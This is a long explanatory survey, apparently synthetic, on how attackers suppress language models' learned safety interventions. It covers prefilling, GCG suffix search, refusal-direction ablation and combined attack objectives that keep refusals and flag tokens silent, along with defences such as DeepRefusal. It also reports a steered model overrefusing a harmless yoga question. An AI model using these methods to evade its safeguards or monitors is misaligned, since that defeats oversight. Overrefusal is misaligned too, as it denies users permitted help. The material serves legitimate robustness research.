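# Can attackers suppress a language model's learned safety interventions?

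## Learned safety interventions and the attackers they face

A learned safety intervention is a protective response that a language model learns in training. The most familiar is refusal, in which the model tells a user that it cannot help with a harmful request. Researchers have also trained models to discard an unsafe answer partway through, to mark an answer as harmful so that the provider can block it, and to misdirect an attacker's search for a working prompt. Whether the model gives any of these responses depends on its input, which an attacker can choose.

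A harmless example shows the difficulty. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained models never to write the word "purple". The training worked, at least for questions people would ordinarily ask. When asked what colour red and blue make, one model answered that they make a colour intermediate between the two.

### How a model writes and how training attaches a response

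A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that means "end".

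The next word is usually picked at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would follow in about a third of runs even though "all" is more likely. Protective responses are therefore probabilistic too. If a model opens with a refusal 95 per cent of the time on some request, a user who sends it ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that doesn't open with a refusal.

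The end token is a special token, a vocabulary entry that signals the surrounding software instead of standing for ordinary text. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, lists one special token for a finished answer and another for a request to use an outside tool. Software should stop generating when either one appears. The model only makes such a token probable, and ordinary code stops the generation, so the token has no effect if that code ignores it.

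Training gives these tokens their meaning. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages: pretraining on very large amounts of text, instruction tuning on requests paired with correct responses, and alignment on pairs of answers that people have labelled as accepted or rejected. The first two stages minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so each step makes the example's continuation a little more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of this sort on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If those examples pair dangerous requests with refusals, the model becomes more likely to refuse dangerous requests. The hope is that this extends to requests that the examples did not contain.

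Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a "refuse" token at the start of every training response that was a refusal and a "respond" token at the start of every other response. The fine-tuned model learned to write the refuse token before refusing, and to refuse once the token was there, although the researchers warn that nothing guarantees this association. An operator can choose a threshold between 0 and 1 and have the software insert the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds that threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals, both justified and mistaken.

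An intervention "fires" when it occurs on a given input. For a refusal, that means the model declines. For a special token, it can mean that the model writes the token or that the token's probability passes a threshold.

### What happens when an intervention fires

Refusal training moves probability away from harmful text and towards a short statement declining the request, so a model that successfully refuses produces no harmful text.

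Discarding deletes an unsafe answer after the model has begun writing it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on examples in which an unsafe answer breaks off at a reset token and a safe answer follows. Once the model has finished, the software deletes everything up to and including the reset token and returns the rest. The rationale is that a model may recognise danger more easily in a half-written answer than in the request alone. *A2D* (2025) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out positions in any order instead of left to right. It trains the model to predict the end token wherever the blanked-out text would be harmful, which halts generation, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

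Flagging adds a mark to a harmful answer and otherwise leaves the answer as it is. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a red flag token during a harmful answer while changing the rest of the answer as little as possible. The provider hides the token from the user and decides what to do with the answer. The provider can also monitor the token's probability at every step, without waiting for the model to produce the token.

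Trapping misdirects the attacker's search. Many attackers run a program that looks for an adversarial suffix, a string that changes the model's response when added to a request. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models so that this search drifts towards suffixes containing certain rare "trap tokens". The search then either stalls without a harmful answer or ends in a suffix that the provider can recognise by its trap tokens.

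A separate classifier can do a similar job from outside the model. The monitor in *LEMON* (2026) reads another model's answer as it is generated and decides at each new token whether to pass it on to the user or halt. The model writing the answer does not need to have learned anything about halting. By contrast, the same network generates both the red flag token and the answer, and the token becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens.

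Built-in detectors and separate classifiers each have advantages. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that a built-in detector improves with the model's abilities, so if an attacker writes in a rare language that the model understands, the detector can use that understanding. But a single network then produces both the harmful answer and the alarm, and a single input can influence both. With a separate classifier, the attacker has to get the answer out of one system and past another. In the purple case, the separate system can be a few lines of code that search the output for the word "purple", and no wording of the question will change what that code does. Harmful text can't be identified by an exact spelling, and a classifier for it is itself a learned function that makes errors, so it doesn't have the word filter's security.

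### Why an attacker can suppress a learned response

Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the probability that an intervention fires depends only on the input. Training raised this probability on a sample of harmful inputs and lowered it on a sample of harmless ones, but did not directly set it for inputs unlike either sample. An attacker searches among those inputs for one where the intervention does not fire and the model still gives the harmful answer. The attacker needs both, because a string that makes the model output gibberish also stops it from refusing.

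Du and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens there are over 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and a suffix that works need not look like human language. No test on ordinary requests covers much of that space. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, where a million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the flaw. Attackers improve on random trials by keeping the changes that bring the model closer to the answer they want. An automated search of this kind found suffixes that made models write "purple", a word they had avoided on ordinary questions.

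Some interventions give the attacker more to suppress than others. A refusal normally comes at the start of an answer, but a reset token can come anywhere. Zhang and colleagues observe that their attacker has to prevent a reset at every token, because the model in effect reassesses the answer each time it adds one.

An intervention can fail by firing too late as well as by not firing at all. Suppose the purple model had a reset token, and the software showed the answer on screen as the model wrote it. By the time the model reset, the user would already have read the word "purple". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines harm in a way that counts this as a failure, since a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever tokens follow. By that standard, a late reset helps only if the software holds the text back until the answer is complete, as Zhang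 and colleagues assume, and this makes users wait. The outside monitor in *LEMON* has a similar limit. It withholds the token at which it halts, but the earlier tokens have already been sent.

An intervention can also fire on time but fail because nothing acts on it. Someone who runs the purple model on their own computer can read the text before the reset token. Xhonneux and colleagues exclude this situation from their claims because flagging a harmful answer doesn't make it less usable. Refusals are less exposed to this problem because the model hasn't written a finished answer that someone could recover. However, whoever runs the model can still alter its weights or internal calculations until it stops refusing.

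### What the attacker can see and do

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and internals and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method that many later tests use, uses gradients to search for adversarial suffixes. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read answers. Grey-box access adds extras such as the probabilities of ordinary tokens, or prefilling, which means supplying the first words of the model's answer so that it continues from them. Papers use these terms differently. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) classify an attacker who sees output scores as "black-box with logits". Xhonneux and colleagues also consider attackers who can fine-tune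 the model through a service the provider offers.

White-box access is now the most common setting for tests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because it allows the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

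For special tokens, however, the term "white-box" can obscure whether an attacker only knows the model or also runs it. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who has the weights and full knowledge of the reset token but must get the harmful answer through the provider's interface, which doesn't accept the token in prompts or let users change its probability. This setup is realistic when a company publishes a model and also sells access to a version of it. An attacker willing to use the published copy doesn't need to suppress the token.

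The assumption that the attacker knows the defence dates back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, which is small and easy to change, has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and allow the defender a secret on two conditions: the defender can replace it easily, and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed quantity that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. The existence of a reset token and the way a model learned to refuse are part of the design, not the key. A defender who wanted to keep a list of trap tokens secret would have to show that the list meets both conditions.

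### Attacks and measures

A static attack is a fixed set of prompts, or a generic method that the tester doesn't adapt to the defence. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to target its weak points. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very little use, because attacks developed against older defences may fail on a new one for incidental reasons. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the attack success originally reported for most of the 12 was close to zero.

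The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains the harmful answer. Some papers report the complement, the defence success rate. Kim and colleagues measure it as the share of responses without the word "purple". They note that the rate under any one attack is only an upper bound on the strength of the defence, because a better attack may lower it.

Definitions of a successful attack also vary. Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces a harmful answer and escapes tracing. Averaged over their tests, attackers obtained harmful answers in 8.27 per cent of attempts, but the rate falls to 1 per cent when traced attempts are not counted as successes. The lower figure applies if the provider blocks traced requests, and the higher one if it only investigates afterwards, because the attacker already has the answer by then.

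A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate has to be reported with the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs on which the intervention fires. A mistaken refusal deprives the user of an answer, whereas a mistaken reset mainly delays it. Zhang and colleagues measured an average delay of about one second before the first useful token, on a set of harmful prompts where resets were frequent. *Snare* uses "false positive rate" to refer to attackers who wrongly believe that they have succeeded, and calls the share of harmless inputs that look like attacks the "false trace rate". The false trace rate was at most 0.38 per cent for two of the three models and between 3.28 and 6.36 per cent for the third.

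When an intervention depends on a threshold, changing the threshold changes both the attack success rate and the false positive rate, so an attack success rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues set the threshold at 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for a third. At 0.001, an answer can count as flagged at a step where the model gives the red flag token a probability of only about one in a thousand.

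## How refusals are triggered and how they fail to fire

Chat software wraps each request in a template before the model reads it. Special tokens in the template mark where the request ends and where the answer should begin. The model represents every token as a vector (a long list of numbers), called an activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, partly by using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. The model computes the probabilities for the first word of its answer from the activation at the last template token, so whatever makes it open with a refusal must already be present there.

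Refusals nearly always begin with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested two safety-trained models on 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

Once an answer opens with a refusal, a model needs little safety training to continue refusing. Qi and colleagues showed this with base models, which have gone through pretraining only. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the test requests, but only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked, and the models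 had already learned that pattern from ordinary text in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its answers.

### Safety training that reaches only the first tokens

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version along the same harmful answers. At every token they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

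D = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

Here v ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary, and P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to v. The divergence is zero where the two models give identical probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer has started, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

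The usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping midway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with a harmful passage and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

The effect on an attack is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two:

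P(harmful answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose training has cut the probability that a model begins a harmful answer to 0.001, but left the probability that it continues one after such an opening at 0.6. The probability of a full harmful answer is then 0.0006, and the model looks safe. An attacker who prefills the opening raises the first probability to 1, so the probability of a full harmful answer becomes 0.6. Qi and colleagues observed a jump of this kind. As they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

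Prefilling attacks succeed far more often on some models than on others. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 95.8 per cent on a Mistral model, 86.8 per cent on Llama 3 8B, 30.1 per cent on Llama 2 7B and 17.5 per cent on Gemma 7B.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) evaluates more than 20 strategies for doing so. Commercial services can block prefilling. In 2024, Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's interface for Claude supported it. Kien Do of TrendAI Research reports that Anthropic has removed the feature as of Claude 4.6 and that the interface now returns an error for any request with a prefilled answer.

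An attacker who cannot prefill the response can still try to make an agreeable opening more likely through the prompt. GCG, a gradient-based suffix search, does this directly, because its usual objective is to maximize the probability of such an opening. Repeated sampling can also produce one by chance.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for what happens in the activations before the first word appears. They ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set, separately for each layer and each template token after the instruction. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

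r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Each combination of layer and token yields one candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that refusal depends on one direction in a model's activations. The researchers found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They removed it by subtracting the part of every activation that lies along it, at all layers and tokens. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the activations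 at a single layer increased refusals of 100 harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one Gemma model replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Because these are interventions, they show that the direction affects whether the model refuses and isn't merely correlated with refusal. They don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence, or might not correspond to anything with a simple name.

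Removing the direction also didn't always produce harmful answers. On another set of 159 requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). With the default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the rate was 22.6 per cent. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 62.9 to 4.4 per cent. The three Qwen models gave harmful answers to at least 75 per cent of the requests with or without a system prompt. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference between the families. In Llama 2, at least, something besides this direction can prevent a harmful answer.

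### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured how closely the final activation aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high with no suffix or the random one, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the adversarial suffix.

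A much larger test followed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests for which GCG had not made it, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. For each pair they computed the "suffix push", the distance that the suffix moves the activation away from refusal:

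push = a · r − a′ · r

In this formula, a is the activation at the end of the request alone, a′ is the activation with the suffix added, and the dot product with r measures how far each lies along the refusal direction.

A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success in all four models. A push one standard deviation larger had odds of success about 3.6 times as high in Llama 3.2 1B, where the relationship was weakest, and about 35 times as high in Llama 2 7B, where it was strongest. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests predicted success only weakly.

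Ball and colleagues then combined the push with two other measures: how strongly the request alone activates the direction, and how far the suffix shifts the activation perpendicular to the direction. The push was the strongest predictor in three models. In the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the request activates the direction mattered more. The three measures and their interactions accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in success in Qwen but only 19 per cent in Llama 3.2. The perpendicular shift helped the attack in two models and hindered it in the other two.

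Some of this relationship is expected. GCG selects suffixes that make an agreeable opening likely, and Arditi and colleagues defined the direction by how strongly it controls refusals, so a suffix that succeeds would tend to produce the push as well. A better test of whether the push causes success is to search for suffixes that produce it and see whether they succeed more often. When Ball and colleagues added a reward for the push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.38 to 2.14 per cent at the best of six weightings, but fell to about 1 per cent at two others. Rewording requests so that they aligned less with the direction also helped suffixes succeed, but the correlations were small, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. If the push were all that a suffix needed, these gains should have been much larger.

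In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for suffixes that reproduce the activations a model would have if it were steered in a chosen direction. The suffixes worked almost perfectly for a direction that makes a model answer in German. For the direction away from refusal, they mostly removed the refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier found harmful content in only some of the answers. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found that suppressing the refusal direction at all layers and tokens worked better than at a single point, and that larger models were resistant at the computing budget used in the study.

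The refusal direction is best understood as a point through which many suffixes act. A suffix that draws attention away from the harmful instruction acts before that point and weakens the refusal signal as a result. A weaker signal makes a refusal less likely but does not by itself produce a harmful answer.

### Whether refusal has a single location

Many components of a network can write to the same direction, and removing that direction cancels all their contributions to it at once.

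*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) gives some evidence that refusal survives the loss of individual attention heads. Switching off up to 20 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt removed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. A white-box attack that instead diverted attention in the layers containing many of these heads turned refusals into compliance on 36 per cent of 200 requests for a Mistral model, 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 1 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

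Srivastava and Panda conclude that refusal arises from how these heads route information and isn't stored in them as removable parts. Their method of selecting heads weakens this conclusion, because a head can attend to the system prompt without contributing much to refusals. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no refusal phrase, even if the answer wasn't harmful.

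There is better evidence for a different division, between recognising harm and refusing. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked both through a prefilling attack using the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the vocabulary words it tends to promote later in the computation. One score measured words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another measured words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", both scaled against activations from 500 harmless requests. Both scores weakened as the model read further into the prefilled text. By the end of that text, the refusal score had fallen to the level of harmless requests, but the harmfulness score was still above that level and stayed detectable as the model continued writing.

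*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) locates the model's assessment of harm mainly in the template tokens that open an answer. Inserting those tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer produces a clear signal of harm, much clearer than the one at the last word written, and the signal grows stronger as the answer gets longer. So in a successful prefilling attack, the model may still carry information that the request is harmful, but the text already written makes a refusal an unlikely continuation.

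### Fixing the first token

Some defences make use of the influence that an answer's opening words have on the rest. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, propose D-STT, which starts every answer with a token that usually begins a refusal. They collected 72 refusals from a model, counted the first tokens, and drew the first token of each new answer from that distribution. The token was nearly always "I", which also began every refusal they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

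The defence can apply to all requests because "I" can also begin a helpful answer. Asked how to wrap a present, Llama 2 began with "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. On harmful requests, the fixed token rules out openings such as "Sure" and makes the familiar refusal more likely. A comparison with the neutral opening "Hi", which only rules out the agreeable openings, shows that both effects contribute. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, "Hi" reduced the success rate on the Vicuna model from 88 to 46 per cent, and the safety token reduced it to 6 per cent.

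Gu and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on the defence. In the first, the prompt told the model to avoid the words that usually come second in a refusal. This never succeeded on Vicuna or Llama 2. In the second, the attacker knew that the answer would start with "I" and used GCG to find suffixes that would make the model continue with a cheerful offer of help. This also had a success rate of 0 per cent on all four models. In one example, the suffix made Llama 2 offer help, but the model then refused anyway.

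This is thin evidence of robustness. The second test used only 20 requests, and zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. The researchers made the suffixes on Llama 2 and tested the other three models only with those. They also targeted a single cheerful phrase, whereas an attacker could try many continuations of "I".

Attacks not designed for D-STT did better. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a task such as completing a story or a piece of code, still succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts on Vicuna, 40 per cent on Gemma 2 and 38 per cent on Qwen 2.5. In one case, Vicuna began with "I have enhanced the code" and then supplied harmful content. When an adaptive attack does worse than a static one, it is most likely because the adaptive attack was weak.

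Fixing more of the opening would leave less room for such continuations, but it harms ordinary answers. Gu and colleagues measured a drop of about 1.5 per cent in the quality of Llama 2's answers to harmless requests when one token was fixed, 11 per cent with two and 23.5 per cent with four. Fixing even one token raised Gemma 2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding questions from 12 to 20.8 per cent, and lowered Qwen 2.5's score on a programming test from 72 to 63 per cent.

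### Keeping the refusal available later in the answer

While D-STT protects one token, Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor tries to preserve the tendency to refuse throughout the answer, without any training. It records the refusal and harmfulness scores just before the answer begins. If either is high enough, it tracks the refusal score while the model reads the prefilled text and writes its own, and reverses any drop. J-Anchor substantially reduced attack success on four models, with both short and long prefills.

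The defence relies on the scores taken before the answer starts. A suffix acts earlier than a prefill, so if it had already lowered both scores, the defence would have little to restore or would not switch on. Combining a suffix with a prefill is therefore the natural adaptive attack.

The other approach is to train the model to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which lowers the second factor in the split above. A reset token works similarly but also deletes the harmful beginning. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that such examples make models much more robust to prefilling, and that putting extra weight on words that mark the turn to refusal, such as "cannot", helps further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines how far into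 an unsafe answer the effect of another training method extends. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses each token averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

Xie and colleagues tested whether this training also protects against other attacks, comparing it with ordinary refusal training and with their own method, DeepRefusal. DeepRefusal uses the same examples and also removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

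| Training | Prefilling | GCG | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.8 | 24.0 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7 | 62.0 | 83.5 |
| Answers that turn to refusal | 3.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Random removal of the direction | 83.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Training on answers that turn to refusal almost eliminated the success of prefilling attacks but did little against removal of the refusal direction. Randomly removing the direction during training had the opposite effect. Shallow training and dependence on a single direction are therefore separate weaknesses. GCG succeeded half the time against either training method alone and 2 per cent of the time against both together, which suggests that suffixes can exploit either weakness. However, the GCG figures come from at most 100 requests per model, and the pattern is less clear elsewhere.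 On Gemma 7B, training on answers that turn to refusal alone reduced GCG's success from 46 to 2 per cent.

The attack in the last column comes closest to an adaptive attack on DeepRefusal, because it removes a direction computed from the defended model itself. Only someone who runs the model can carry it out. The defence held on Llama 3 and Gemma but not on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time.

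The added training also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused, from 20 per cent with the turning answers alone to 28.5 per cent with DeepRefusal. The protection did not extend to every other kind of attack. On Mistral, an attack that presents harmful requests as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time.

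## How an adaptive attack is designed and judged

Researchers developed most adaptive attack methods while working on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as trucks and dogs. An attacker changes a picture's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier mislabels it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

### Lessons from image classifiers

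Several groups tried to detect and reject adversarial examples after attempts to classify them correctly kept failing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against three attackers. One did not know that a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew how it worked but not its parameters. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images.

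One of these detectors closely resembles a red flag token. Its designers retrained the classifier with an additional label, "adversarial", so that the same network both classified images and flagged attacks. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5 per cent of adversarial examples made without knowledge of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and they had to change the images only about 10 per cent more than before the retraining.

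Knowing how a defence worked was not always enough to break it on the first attempt. Another detector ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and rejected any picture on which the runs disagreed too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this disagreement to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered pictures. The disagreement could vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the attack's other goals. They then searched for pictures that fooled many randomly altered copies of the network at once. This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, although it had to change the pictures much more than an attack on an undefended classifier would. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence was fairly strong. Their work made writing a new attack objective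 part of testing each defence.

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong because it makes the gradient useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. They broke six completely and one partly.

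One of the seven defences recoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Brightness could then change only in jumps, so attackers had no usable gradient to follow. The designers combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples, and reported that the model still classified 80 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they ran the model, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent that training on adversarial examples achieves without the encoding.

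The paper also gave testers five warning signs that a gradient search has broken down:

- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes to the picture doesn't increase success.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the changes.

The brightness encoding had shown the first sign, because pictures made on a different model had already reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent. Some designers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that their gradients were sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this because the signs miss some cases of gradient obfuscation.

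By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The new attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the designers' own. The difficult part was working out which component of each defence to target and what the search should optimise, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers can't automate this work.

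### Combining two goals in one score

An attacker facing a learned safety intervention has two goals, the harmful answer and a silent intervention, but a search needs a single number to minimise. The usual approach is to add a term for each:

score(x) = L(x) + w × F(x)

Here x is the input. L(x) is the behaviour loss, which falls as the answer the attacker wants becomes more likely. F(x) measures how strongly the intervention fires, for instance as the probability of a special token. The weight w sets how much F(x) counts relative to L(x) in the search.

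Suppose a search has found two candidates, A and B, and will keep the one with the lower score.

| Candidate | Behaviour loss | Firing probability | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.700 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.904 | 0.92 |

The search keeps A at a weight of 1 and B at a weight of 5, switching from A to B at about 2.

Which candidate is the better attack depends on how the intervention works. If the behaviour loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted answer, A gets that answer 61 per cent of the time and B gets it 41 per cent of the time. The first case is an intervention that has one chance to fire, independently of the answer. A then succeeds in 0.61 × 0.80, or about 49 per cent, of attempts, and B in about 40 per cent.

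Suppose the intervention has an independent chance to fire at each of 100 tokens, as a reset token might. The probability that it never fires is 0.80^100 for A, or about two in ten billion. For B it is 0.996^100, or 67 per cent, so B succeeds in about 27 per cent of attempts. A tester who chose a weight of 1 would keep A and report an almost perfect defence, missing B, which a weight of 5 would have selected.

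If the weight is very large, the search may settle on gibberish that never triggers the intervention but doesn't produce the answer either.

Data Sentinel is a defence that checks a text by asking a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defence flags the text. Nasr and colleagues therefore needed an attack that made the main model likely to give the attacker's target answer and the second model likely to repeat the key. They calculated the attack's score by adding the perplexity of the target answer to 1.5 times the perplexity of the key. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model.

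Even a carefully chosen weight fails if the two terms change on very different scales, as Carlini and Wagner found with the randomised detector. A firing probability can cause the same problem because it may fall from 0.2 to 0.0002 while the behaviour loss barely changes. Logits vary much less than probabilities, so objectives that use them are easier to balance.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend using a single term in the attack's objective where one will do, and making the objective consistent, so that a better score always means a stronger attack. If it is inconsistent, even a perfect search can fail. One of their thirteen cases was a detector that compared the classifier's scores for a picture with its scores after adding random noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. Instead of adding a term for the detector, Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture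 from another category and searched for a change that gave the attacked picture the same scores. The detector caught at most 17 per cent of the results, and none once they also accounted for the noise in the search.

### Four ways of searching

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a four-step loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates whatever generates the next candidates. A fixed set of prompts has no such loop. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can learn where the defence works and where it fails.

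**Gradients.** This family requires white-box access, and GCG is its standard example. GCG's behaviour loss is

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | request, suffix, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of a fixed, agreeable opening. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, describe the procedure. The search starts from a suffix of meaningless filler. At each position, the gradient indicates which replacement tokens are most likely to lower the loss. The program runs the model on a random sample of these replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss and begins again. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the cost of the default version at 500 gradient computations and 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request.

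Gradient search works much better on images than on text. The gradient predicts the effect of very small changes well, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. But an attack on text has to replace whole tokens, and the real effect may be quite different from the prediction. This is why GCG has to try so many replacements. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work on the wording directly.

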